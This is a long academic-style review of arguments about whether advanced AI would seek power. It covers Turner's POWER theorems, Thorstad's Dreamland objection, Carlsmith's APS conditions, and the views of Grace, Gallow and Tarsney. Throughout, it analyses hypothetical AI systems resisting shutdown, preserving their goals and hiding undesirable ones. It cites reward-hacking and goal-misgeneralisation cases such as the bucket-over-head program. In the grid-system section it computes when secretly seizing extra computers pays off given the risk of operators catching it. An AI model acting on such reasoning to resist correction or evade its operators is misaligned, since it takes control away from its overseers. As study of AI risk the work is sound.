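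If rewards are attached to states, the agent can't care how it reached a state unless the state records how. A model of a chess player who wants to win without cheating must include "won honestly" and "won by cheating" as different states. Adding such records changes the number of states, and so may change which options contain copies of others. Rearranging rewards also ignores any resemblance between states. Someone who likes tea will probably like a slightly larger cup of tea, but most rearrangements of her preferences would break this connection.

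If the agent isn't optimal, an option it can't find may be useless to it. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has a person pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that she has the power to win. They describe an environment with an astronomical number of actions. Half lead to a state on the left, where half the actions lead to one permanent state and half to another. The rest lead to a state on the right, which has three permanent states, but the agent can reach two of them only by choosing one particular action for each. The state on the right has more POWER by the original definition, but an agent that is still learning will probably never find those two actions, so in practice the state on the left gives it more choice.

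They therefore suggest calculating POWER with the policies the agent knows. If rewards are independent and uniform, the agent's POWER at the start is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach three of the five permanent states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. Turner later extended the main results to some agents that are not optimal.

The discount rate matters most when avoiding shutdown delays the reward. Suppose the corridor in the four-state example takes one step to cross and gives no reward. Avoiding shutdown is then better only if γ times the best of the other three rewards is greater than the reward for shutdown.

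| Discount rate γ | Arrangements in which avoiding shutdown is better |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 of 24 |
| 0.6 | 12 of 24 |
| 0.3 | 6 of 24 |
| 0.2 | 0 of 24 |

An impatient agent accepts shutdown here even when it would prefer to be somewhere else in the long run. LeCun replied that people could turn the robot off once it had brought the coffee, and this reply doesn't depend on discounting. With no more reward to earn, the robot is indifferent between all its options, and the theorems don't count such ties.

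### Dreamland

Turner admitted in 2019 that nobody could calculate POWER for a realistic environment. He suggested asking instead in what kind of environment avoiding shutdown would not be convergent, and whether the real world is like that. In 2024 Thorstad described an environment of this kind, challenging the premise that shutdown is a single permanent state.

He takes the two-room example and replaces the shutdown state with a large region called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states there in one step, but it can never leave. Nothing that happens there affects anyone else, and each state might be a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain copies of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem that implies most reward functions favour the right-hand room over the left then also implies that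 most favour entering Dreamland.

This reversal would occur in the four-state example if shutdown led to nine permanent states instead of one. The best of the twelve rewards would then be in Dreamland in three quarters of the arrangements. The three states outside Dreamland, and what the agent could do to people in them, would be the same as before.

Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues have two possible answers, both uncomfortable. They could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this sensible, but they would have to give up counting states without asking what the agent values. Or they could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case people could easily remedy the danger by building a Dreamland and telling the agents about it.

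The first answer is the better one. Modelling a switched-off machine as nine states instead of one doesn't give a coffee-fetching robot any more reason to be switched off. A defender can say that a model should separate two states only if they would often differ in value under the goals that people are likely to give machines or that training is likely to produce. Differences in coffee, money, people and much else outside the machine might matter under such goals, but differences inside Dreamland would matter under very few of them. This defence of the original conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a belief about which goals are likely, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to need no such belief.

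The second answer has a problem that Thorstad doesn't discuss. If a company gives a machine the goal of making money on the stock market, every state in Dreamland is worth nothing to the machine, so it will stay out even if most rearrangements of its rewards would send it in. A real Dreamland would therefore not be much of a remedy. A count of rearrangements also can't show that the machine will resist shutdown, because that too depends on the goal it actually has.

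Thorstad also asks why anyone should care about the rearrangements. An agent acts on its own reward function, or on its beliefs about rewards if it is uncertain, so it makes no difference to the agent that a shuffled version would have favoured something else. The count could still matter to an outside observer who thinks that designers might easily have produced a shuffled version by mistake, but that claim needs an argument. He imagines an agent that can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If these lead to four outcomes with different moral values, 18 of the 24 rearrangements favour harming her, but that is hardly a reason to expect a person with ordinary morals to do so.

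Turner had partly anticipated this in the first version. He wrote that the worry was not about people choosing the goals of powerful agents at random. But if most randomly chosen goals lead to dangerous behaviour, he argued, people should have a specific reason to believe that their intended reward function won't. This is a reasonable demand, and LeCun's safeguards are an attempt to meet it. But a designer with good evidence about her system's goals has already met at least part of it.

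### Goals about whole histories

Turner later found that convergence can also disappear without any change to the environment if the agent's utility function ranks whole histories of actions and observations instead of states. For example, suppose an agent acts three times, choosing between two actions each time. With its first action, it either accepts or resists shutdown. If it accepts, its screen goes blank and its last two actions have no effect. If it resists, each combination of later actions produces something different on the screen.

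| What the utility function ranks | Possible histories after accepting shutdown | Possible histories after resisting | Share of rankings that put a history with resistance first |
|---|---|---|---|
| actions and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| observations only | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |

When actions count, there are four histories in which the agent resists shutdown and four in which it doesn't, because four sequences of two further actions are still possible after its screen goes blank. Swapping the utilities of matching histories turns any utility function that favours resisting into one that favours shutdown, so neither choice is better for most utility functions. When only observations count, the four histories with a blank screen become one, and resisting is better for four rankings in five.

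The obvious objection is that a goal of the first kind can depend on which buttons the agent presses after the buttons have stopped working. Hardly anyone would want a machine with such a goal, and one could deny that a machine performs any actions once it is off. If its last two actions don't count, only one history can follow shutdown, and resisting shutdown is again optimal for most goals.

But goals about actions can be ordinary. A person who refuses to lie may care about what she does even when nobody will ever know, and a designer might want a machine to obey an instruction to stop, whatever the results. Utility functions over histories can easily express such goals, and they can also express any behaviour at all, which is the difficulty Omohundro's early critics raised. If every such function counts equally, agents no longer converge on survival, even in an environment where staying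 on lets them reach far more states of the world. To restore the convergence, one has to assume that agents' goals are mostly about what happens in the world and seldom about what the agents themselves do, and no description of the environment can supply that premise.

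## Carlsmith in 2021: planning and strategic awareness as stated conditions

Having many options makes no difference to a system that can't plan or doesn't know what more power would let it do. Turner and colleagues' main theorems avoid this problem because they are about optimal policies, which by definition earn as much reward as possible. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered systems that people might build by 2070, so he had to say which abilities they would need before the usefulness of power could affect what they did. He wrote the report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and took account of sceptics such as Zador and LeCun.

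His argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build the relevant systems by 2070, and the second is that people will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in these ways and cause over a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that the problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. In April 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. Thorstad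 notes that instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises.

### Where the conditions came from

Two undated articles that Carlsmith credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, both on the website Arbital, had already separated planning from an understanding of one's own situation. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, which is about agents that choose actions by predicting their consequences, lists what people assume when they infer that a paperclip maximiser would improve its own mind. The machine has to predict what will happen if it improves itself and if it doesn't, and expect more paperclips if it does. It also has to rank outcomes by the number of paperclips and act on the option it predicts will produce more.

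A chess program that searches many moves ahead meets similar conditions, but only within the game. A person can see that a good move could help her win a game and then a tournament, and that she could use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* describes the point at which a machine understands its own place in the wider world. Once it understands that it runs on a computer, that it can do nothing after a shutdown, and that its programmers have beliefs and goals, it can start to work out how to keep them from switching it off.

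Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued in 2019 that people could automate most tasks with specialised AI services and never build a unified agent. Carlsmith agreed that many tasks, such as translation, might not need an agent, but he pointed out that several services can together form one. Suppose a company replaces its chief executive with four systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the four systems plan to raise the company's earnings, even though none of them has that goal individually.

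Carlsmith thought his overall analysis was closest to Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Ngo had discussed systems that learn general skills first and can then pick up new tasks from little data. Training such a system is one way a company might end up with a planner it didn't set out to build. Ngo also considered systems that come to want power for its own sake because having power had correlated with success in training. Carlsmith set that possibility aside and concentrated on power sought as a means to other goals.

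### The three properties

Carlsmith calls a system with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness an APS system. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at that level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system need not match humans at everything. Carlsmith's argument needs this condition because a weak system could also seek power, for example by trying to copy itself onto other machines, but would pose little threat.

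The other two properties explain why a system would seek power at all. A system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to form plans that serve its objectives and carries them out. Carlsmith's standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. The system's workings only have to fit the definition closely enough to justify the predictions one would make about a planner. Carlsmith doesn't specify how it must represent its objectives or search for plans.

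A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses this condition alongside "situational awareness", a system's awareness that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. A system could have one without the other. For example, it might know that it is in training but not know what money can buy.

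Carlsmith applied these definitions to several systems of the time. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was an agentic planner, but it had no strategic awareness because its models covered only the Go board. He classed MuZero as a planner too, because it learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves. Various self-driving cars also seemed to him to plan, but their models were too narrow for strategic awareness. He left open whether GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, did anything like planning when it generated text. Writing an excellent business plan on request would not have been enough to show that it did, since a system plans only if it chooses its output because the output promotes its objectives. To be strategically aware, it must also use what it knows about power in making that choice.

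### What Carlsmith does not assume

Carlsmith writes that an agentic planner need not contain an explicit objective function or maximise expected utility. Its objectives may be complicated, short-term, or vary with circumstances, and it may plan only some of the time. It may be unable to modify itself or to learn while in use, and it may only be able to answer questions.

| Premise in Omohundro's argument | Its place in Carlsmith's argument |
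|---|---|
| The system can redesign itself | dropped |
| Avoiding losses turns the system into an expected utility maximiser | dropped |
| The system has one utility function, which it protects | dropped, since objectives can vary with circumstances |
| The system acts in the world and can predict the effects | kept, as agentic planning and strategic awareness |
| The system has machines and resources within reach | not needed to be an APS system, but needed to gain power |
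| Nobody has counteracted the drives | kept, in the phrase "by default" |

With these changes, the argument avoids most of the objections to Omohundro's coherence argument. It no longer depends on whether a machine with circular preferences would repair them, or on whether avoiding losses requires a utility function.

But expected utility also gave Omohundro an exact rule for when a machine would accept a loss or a risk to get more resources. If we know only that a system plans in pursuit of objectives, we can't calculate when it would accept such losses or risks to gain power. Carlsmith also repeats Bostrom's list of convergent means, which includes preserving one's goals, but a system whose objectives change with its circumstances may have no settled goal to preserve.

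Carlsmith's definition of an APS system doesn't mention the system's opportunities to act, but he considers them later in the report, where he discusses how people might control a system's circumstances. A question-answering system in a sealed room can be an APS system. It could recognise that a bank account would be useful, but it would have to persuade someone to open one, and whether it tries depends on who reads its answers.

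### The hypothesis

Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. If a trading program loses money because it misjudged a share price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, since its objective was the one its designers wanted. A system is fully aligned if no physically possible input would cause it to behave in a misaligned way.

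Carlsmith's Instrumental Convergence hypothesis applies to APS systems that are not fully aligned and whose misaligned behaviour involves some strategically aware planning in pursuit of problematic objectives. He expects such a system, "in general and by default", to also seek power in misaligned ways on at least some inputs.

Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of final goals, good or bad, whereas Carlsmith starts from systems whose objectives are already flawed. He acknowledges that a system with good objectives will also have reasons to seek power, but its objectives can include limits on how it does so. Because his hypothesis assumes flawed objectives, it can't show that AI systems are likely to have them. He argues for that separately, from the difficulty of specifying and training the right objectives.

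Carlsmith's example of misaligned behaviour without power-seeking is a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but during certain storms it supplies only A. This could do a lot of harm, but the harm stays within the grid. The system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying A, or resisted the operators' attempts to take it off the grid.

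A single possible input is enough to satisfy the hypothesis, so it predicts less than one might expect. Suppose the grid system would take over other computers only if somebody left a password in its instructions, and nobody ever does. The system then fits the hypothesis without ever seeking power. Carlsmith calls a system "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it doesn't seek power in misaligned ways on the inputs it actually receives, and he says this is what people ultimately care about. Predicting a catastrophe requires a further premise about which inputs the system will receive.

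The main reason for the hypothesis is that power helps with objectives almost by definition. Carlsmith defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment, and he refers readers to Turner for a formal version. The claims that are not true by definition are that money, computing, energy and social influence are power in this sense, which is plausible, and that a system able to recognise this will usually act on it. He insists that the hypothesis is empirical and could be false.

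### How long the objective lasts

Carlsmith's definition allows short-term objectives, but he expects them to produce much less power-seeking. Gaining power often requires an early sacrifice, such as behaving well for months to be deployed, and a system whose objectives cover only the next few hours has little reason to make one.

How short a system's time horizon must be to be safe depends on what the system can do. Suppose a system makes steady progress towards its objective and could double its speed with more computers, but would make no progress while getting them. If getting them takes three days, it is worthwhile only if the system cares about progress more than six days ahead. If a more capable system can get them in an hour, it only has to care about progress more than two hours ahead. Carlsmith warns that a time horizon that is safe for one system may be unsafe for a more capable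 one.

He also doubts that developers will stick to short-term objectives, because people want to automate long-term work such as running factories and companies. Training on tasks with many sequential steps may also produce longer-term objectives, even if no one intends it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is less convinced that this leads to danger. People often have goals years away but rarely a hundred years away, so she thinks demand for systems with extremely long-term goals may be limited. This is a fair point about conquering the universe, but it is weaker against smaller kinds of power-seeking, because a system with a five-year objective has plenty of time to benefit from extra money or computers.

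### Hide and seek

Carlsmith's evidence that AI systems can discover the usefulness of resources comes from an OpenAI experiment. Two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in an environment with blocks and ramps that they could move and lock in place. The hiders received reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing the hiders, but neither team received any for touching the objects.

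The hiders learned to block the entrances to their room. The seekers then learned to get in using a ramp, and the hiders learned to take the ramp into the room and lock it before the seekers could reach it. In another environment, the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes, and the hiders learned to lock every box and ramp. The hiders had no direct use for the ramps and took them only to keep them from the seekers.

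This is a small example of convergence, since two teams with opposite goals both tried to control the same objects. It also shows that agents can learn this behaviour in training when they are not directly rewarded for it. But there were only two goals, the environment gave both teams obvious reasons to want the objects, and no third party punished either team for taking them. Carlsmith adds that the researchers were not trying to discourage the behaviour and seemed to have designed the environment to see whether agents would learn to use tools.

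It is also unclear how much the agents planned. Arbital describes a program that learns to play Pong by repeating whatever worked before, without any model of what will happen if it moves the paddle. The hiders may have learned to lock ramps in much the same way. If so, the experiment is poor evidence for a hypothesis about planners, but it shows that a system can take control of resources without meeting Carlsmith's conditions. Carlsmith mentions another version of the argument that relies on this possibility. If a system has learned to bring about some result in many complex circumstances, one might expect it to do so in a new circumstance where that requires power. He thinks this version is weaker if training also rewarded the system for getting the result without visibly seeking power.

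### Do the conditions suffice?

Suppose the grid system is an APS system whose objective is to supply town A in as many storms as possible. It currently supplies A in 90 storms out of 100. If it took over more computers, it would supply A in 98, but if the operators caught it, they would replace it and A would have power in only 50. With a one in ten chance of being caught, taking the computers gives an expected 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 50 = 93.2 storms, so the system does better to take them. With a one in four chance, the expected number is 86, so the same system, with the same planning ability, knowledge and objective, does better to leave them alone.

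Agentic planning and strategic awareness allow the system to notice that the computers would help, but also that its operators might stop it. Carlsmith accepts this, and says that power-seeking in practice depends on how an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact. It makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He uses the comparison to answer people who say that humans are rarely power-hungry. Humans might be if power were easy to get, as it might be for a very capable system.

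Even when power would be worth the risk, a system might never consider seeking it. Carlsmith imagines a grid system that plans strategically to favour town A but doesn't consider plans that involve gaining power. Training might produce such a habit, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they observe. He is doubtful, because the system would have to use a broad and accurate model of the world while consistently overlooking one of the most useful facts in it. Most people rarely consider murder, which seems similar, but murder seldom serves their objectives. He expects people to consider it more in violent and lawless places, where it serves them more often.

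He also admits that his definitions may hide part of the argument. He tried to define agentic planning and strategic awareness so that one can validly predict that a system will seek power if it is pursuing a problematic objective, power would promote that objective, and its models allow it to recognise this. The danger is that someone might use a weak sense of planning to show that companies will build planners, and a strong sense to show that planners will seek power. A defender could also use the strong sense to dismiss any counterexample by saying that the system wasn't really planning. In 2025 Carlsmith published a longer list of prerequisites.

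### Grace on degrees of goal-directedness

Katja Grace, who wrote her list of objections for the research group AI Impacts, thinks the ambiguity about planning is a serious gap. It is easy to see why many expected utility maximisers would want to control everything, but no physical system can do all the computation that maximising requires. Grace calls systems that push towards goals without being maximisers "pseudo-agents", and counts humans among them.

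Planning and strategic awareness come in degrees. An ordinary thermostat is near one end of the range. A better one might also control the windows, and one near the other end might keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. Grace thinks many useful systems could stay well short of that extreme. A robot might tidy a house by following an enormous number of rules, such as moving north if it is in the hallway. Nothing in these rules would lead it to look for strange new ways of keeping the house tidy, or to make itself more consistent.

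The house robot doesn't plan, so it isn't a counterexample to Carlsmith's hypothesis. Grace's more difficult case is a system that tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It forecasts the market and makes strategic plans, but it never develops technology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers made it behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable. This system plausibly meets all of Carlsmith's conditions, so if developers can easily build it, the step from planning to extreme power-seeking is much weaker than it looks. Grace doesn't show that they can, but she is right that a system can reliably promote an outcome without taking every effective opportunity to do so.

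She also doubts that a pseudo-agent would necessarily improve itself into a maximiser. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, so it decides to value them equally. The cycle remains, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. She suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but doesn't know.

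### Will people build planners anyway?

Some defenders reply that people will build strongly goal-directed systems because these are the most useful. Carlsmith says that running experiments, selling products and winning political campaigns all seem to benefit from planning with a good model of the world. Even for a task that doesn't require planning, training a general planner may be the most efficient approach. Planning might also arise as a by-product of training a system to do something else. He gives most weight to usefulness, and says it would be a "substantial source of comfort" if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. But he warns that people have often been wrong when they predicted that AI would need the abilities humans use for a task. Arbital similarly argues that if people tried to remove planning from AI by building a system that only answers questions, they would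 probably ask it for plans and then carry them out.

Grace replies that incentives push both towards and away from goal-directedness. A goal-directed system is valuable because its user can give it an objective and leave the strategy to it. But if strong maximisers tend to do things their users don't want, users will prefer something weaker, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favour an intermediate level of goal-directedness, though she accepts that it will probably be higher than is good for society, because some of the harm will fall on people other than the user.

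Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, think the difficulty of the task matters more than how closely a system resembles a maximiser. They agree that a weak pseudo-agent could drive a car safely. But if a system reliably does something that all of humanity currently can't, it must find routes nobody has thought of, and they expect most of those routes to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition would make tasks harder over time. A system that places advertisements well enough to win an election may be harmless, but the other party will then want one that can beat it. They expect people to avoid systems they know will turn out badly, but think a safety method could work for years and then fail suddenly. They also think stopping anyone else from building a catastrophic AI would be difficult enough for their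 argument to apply, though they admit this rests on "fuzzy intuitions".

An unsolved problem needs a new solution almost by definition, but the solution need not involve new ways of gaining power. A system could search widely for a molecule that treats cancer while hardly searching for ways to influence governments. Carlsmith himself suggests that an APS system skilled at one kind of research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, would be much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. Jenner and Treutlein's argument is stronger for tasks like winning the election, where other people are trying to stop the system and influencing them is a large part of the task.

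## Philosophers separate usefulness from pursuit, 2023 to 2026

A person can plan well, know what more money would do for her, and still choose not to pursue it. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses himself as the example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He would refrain because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, not because of the effort involved.

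### From useful to catastrophic

The example separates the two claims in Bostrom's definition: goal realization, which is about what is useful, and goal pursuit, which is about what agents will do. One can consider goals one at a time, but an agent usually has several. Suppose the stolen money would be worth 30 to the goals that money serves, and the harm to other people counts 100 against stealing it. The money is still useful for each of those goals, but he does better to stay at home. Goal pursuit follows from goal realization only with the added premises that the agent has no other goals that outweigh the gain and that it doesn't simply refuse the means.

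Thorstad credits the separation to Gallow and to his own 2023 blog post. Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he might fail and because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. He complains that people say an AI system "will be incentivised" to do something without saying whether they mean that success would be useful to it or that trying would be rational.

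Some people have told him that a superintelligence would face much lower costs. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is already assuming something about the agent's desires. His answer is right about scruples and impatience, but less convincing about skill, since a better planner can get the same computers sooner and with less chance of failure, whatever it wants them for.

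Even if goal pursuit is true, catastrophe doesn't follow, because the claim doesn't specify how much power an agent will pursue. Thorstad pursues money mildly, by hoping to receive a salary every month. Far fewer people rob banks for it, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control of the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. He therefore states a third claim, catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The claim requires one premise about how much is enough for the agent and another about how little it minds what happens to everyone else.

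### Five challenges to the theorems

In 2024 Thorstad raised five general challenges to the theorems about power-seeking. One, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems don't establish catastrophic goal pursuit. Some are about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, and others show only that an agent has some incentive to gain power. Defenders can accept this and reply, as Tarsney does, that a theorem was only meant to supply one step of the argument. Tarsney names two further steps: that people would find it hard to be confident, before deployment, that training had removed a default tendency to seek power, and that a superhuman system with that tendency would be dangerous. The reply is fair, but the argument then depends mostly on those two steps.

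The "wise fool" problem is that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to reasons against doing so. Many of the theorems use reinforcement learning models, in which an agent learns from rewards, and Thorstad notes that psychologists consider such models badly incomplete as accounts of humans. He adds that a system trained on a simple reward may develop a rich internal structure. A defender can answer that the reward function in these models describes what an agent wants, not how it thinks, and that by the orthogonality thesis a sophisticated mind can want something simple. This answer shows that such an agent is possible, but doesn't establish how often training would produce one.

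His complaint about designer neutrality is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, although people want to know what will happen given the choices those designers make. Turner's answer, in 2019, was that if most goals lead to trouble, designers need a specific reason to trust the one they chose. Tarsney's premise about training serves a similar purpose, but it does assume something about designers, and Tarsney says it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard.

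Threat durability requires that a threat survive easy fixes, such as the Dreamland that Thorstad added to Turner's model. The defenders' best reply is that a fix has to work outside the model, and everyone who builds a dangerous system has to use it. For example, people still die of diseases for which cheap vaccines exist. But if a one-line change to a model reverses its conclusion, the model gives little reason to expect the problem to be hard.

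Thorstad addresses amorality last. Existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, so he thinks nobody may simply assume that a superintelligence would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong. He also thinks nobody may assume that it would understand but not care. Most defenders would accept the first point and dispute the second, since a con artist can understand honesty without caring about it. They do offer an argument that AI systems will care about the wrong things, and Thorstad took it up next.

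### The argument from misalignment

By 2026 Thorstad had kept only premise shifting and threat durability from the list, and had added the objection that we can learn little about how an agent will act by rearranging its rewards. The paper's main addition is his reply to what he calls the argument from misalignment. The argument's claims are that people will soon deploy many AI systems with undesirable goals, and that such systems would probably pursue some things to a catastrophic degree.

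Defenders give three reasons to expect AI systems to have undesirable goals. First, designers often reward a stand-in for what they want. For example, a program rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, a goal that worked in training may fail elsewhere. One agent trained to open chests with keys came to collect keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it ignored the chests. Third, people may not notice a bad goal, particularly if the system has reason to hide it.

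Thorstad accepts that all of this happens to some degree, but some undesirable goals are harmless, such as slightly overvaluing situations in which people drink green tea. The argument requires a much worse goal, and he describes two possibilities. A system might give human disempowerment far too little negative weight, such as −1 when −1,000,000 would be right. Or it might give disempowerment a large negative weight but value something else so much that an achievable amount outweighs it. For example, if disempowerment counts −1,000,000 and each paperclip counts 1, a machine that can make two million paperclips has a reason to make them even if doing so disempowers humans. The second case is harder to rule out, because a designer could check the weight on disempowerment, find it suitably large, and miss the problem.

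He doubts that capable systems will have goals this bad. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The reply was no, with sensible moral reasons, although the instruction had mentioned none. He also expects broader training to leave less room for mistakes like the one about keys.

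The test is good evidence against the old idea that a machine would follow its instructions absurdly literally, but weak evidence about how a model would act, because the model only had to describe what it would do and the right answer was obvious. Broad training helps most in situations that resemble the training, and a real chance to take control of the world would not closely resemble anything a system had met before. But Thorstad is right that a robot with a bucket on its head is far from catastrophic goal pursuit. Both sides are now arguing about what training does to goals, a question that Bostrom's thesis was supposed to let people ignore.

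### An agent with random desires

Gallow grants the defenders much more than Thorstad does. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who is perfectly rational and whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He asks what she would probably do.

A "world" is a complete way things could turn out, and D(W) is a number for how well world W satisfies Sia's desires. His three main assumptions are that D(W) has the same expected value for every world, that its probability distribution is symmetric around that value, and that learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives us no information about how much she likes the others. Sia maximises expected utility in the usual way, with D(W) as the value of each world and P_A(W) as its probability if she does A.

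In a single decision between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the options are. If the choice is between taking over a power station and dancing the Macarena, each has a probability of 1/2 of being favoured.

With three or more options, a small bias appears. Suppose each D(W) follows the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of EU(A) is then

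σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²),

which is σ if A leads to one world for certain and smaller if A could lead to many. An average of many random numbers is rarely extreme, so an option with an uncertain result is rarely the best of the bunch (or the worst). Suppose option A has a certain result, while B and C each lead to one of two worlds with equal probability. Sia then chooses A with a probability of about 0.37, and B and C with about 0.32 each. Gallow describes this as a bias towards leaving less to chance. In a single decision it can never give an option more than an even chance of being best, because that option would still have to beat each rival, and it beats any one of them only half the time.

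These results assume that Sia may care about the action itself as well as what follows from it, so each possible world can result from only one action. Gallow thinks this is true of the real world. If Sia loves calculating digits of pi, for example, she may not want to stop to reuse humanity's atoms. Turner found something similar when he let utility functions rank whole histories.

The assumption makes convergence harder to find, and a defender may suspect that it rules out instrumental value from the start. If how much Sia likes a world where she calculates pi on a big computer is independent of how much she likes one where she does it on a small computer, then a big computer isn't a means to anything she wants. This objection applies mainly to single decisions. In a sequence of decisions, an early choice can be useful because of the later choices it allows, and Gallow does find convergence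 in that case.

### Keeping or changing one's desires

In one of his examples, Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or she can first change her desires, after which she will certainly choose a. She can therefore reach three worlds: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a.

Gallow concludes only that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires. If her liking for each world comes from the same distribution, the probability is exactly 2/3, because she changes her desires only if the third world is the best of the three, which has a probability of 1/3. If she cared only about the prize, she would prefer to keep her desires whenever she liked b better and would be indifferent otherwise. If she tossed a coin when indifferent, she would keep them with a probability of 3/4.

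The result depends on how many worlds involve keeping her desires and how many involve changing them. If there were three ways to change her desires, each leading to its own world, she could reach five worlds, only two of which involve keeping her desires. The probability of keeping them would fall to 2/5. Gallow says that the bias holds in many simple decisions but not in all.

Preserving options works the same way. Suppose Sia sees a new prize each day for ten days and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. She takes the first prize only if it is her favourite of the ten, so on the first day she waits with probability 9/10. This assumes she plans by predicting what her later selves will choose. Gallow finds the same bias in an agent that picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, for the simpler reason that only one plan takes the first prize and all the others wait.

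### Why the biases don't point at humanity

None of these tendencies is obviously a tendency to disempower people. Trying to eliminate humanity would leave much to chance, since the result would depend on how people responded. Sia would also leave more to chance by improving her own mind, because she can't foresee what her improved self would choose. A world without people might also offer her fewer choices, because agents constantly force decisions on one another.

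A bias towards having choices does not protect the agent's life either. Gallow imagines that the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Suppose the game allows up to ten rounds and she is equally likely to adopt any of the eleven plans, from never playing to playing all ten times. Ten of those plans begin with a round of roulette, so she will probably take the path that offers more choices. Her chance of surviving, averaged over the eleven plans, is about 0.47, which means she is more likely than not to die.

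He considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. It might lead Sia to resist if people wanted to switch her off to change her desires. But people may also be useful to her, depending on what she wants, and a real decision would involve many other considerations. He adds that an action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

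Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, and that a stronger conclusion requires more assumptions about Sia's desires or her situation. A defender of Bostrom's claim can fairly point out that Gallow chose the situations. Gallow admits he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face, so he can't say how often the biases would matter in practice.

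### Tarsney's definition of power

Tarsney thinks power is convergent after all, and he tries to define the sense in which it is. His agent moves through a decision tree where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. A complete strategy determines the probability of each final outcome, and he calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent's power at any point depends on which lotteries it can still bring about.

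As the first section explained, his random agent has goals that favour no outcome in advance. He rules out indifference to everything, but no other possible goals. A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two of them is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to take the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it is practically certain to.

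Three small choices illustrate his ways of comparing power. Suppose there are three outcomes, red, blue and green, and the agent never values any two equally.

| First branch | Second branch | Chance that a random agent takes the first |
|---|---|---|
| choose red or blue | red for certain | 3/4 |
| raise any one colour to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/4 | each colour has a probability of 1/3 | 1 |
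| choose red or blue | green for certain | 2/3 |

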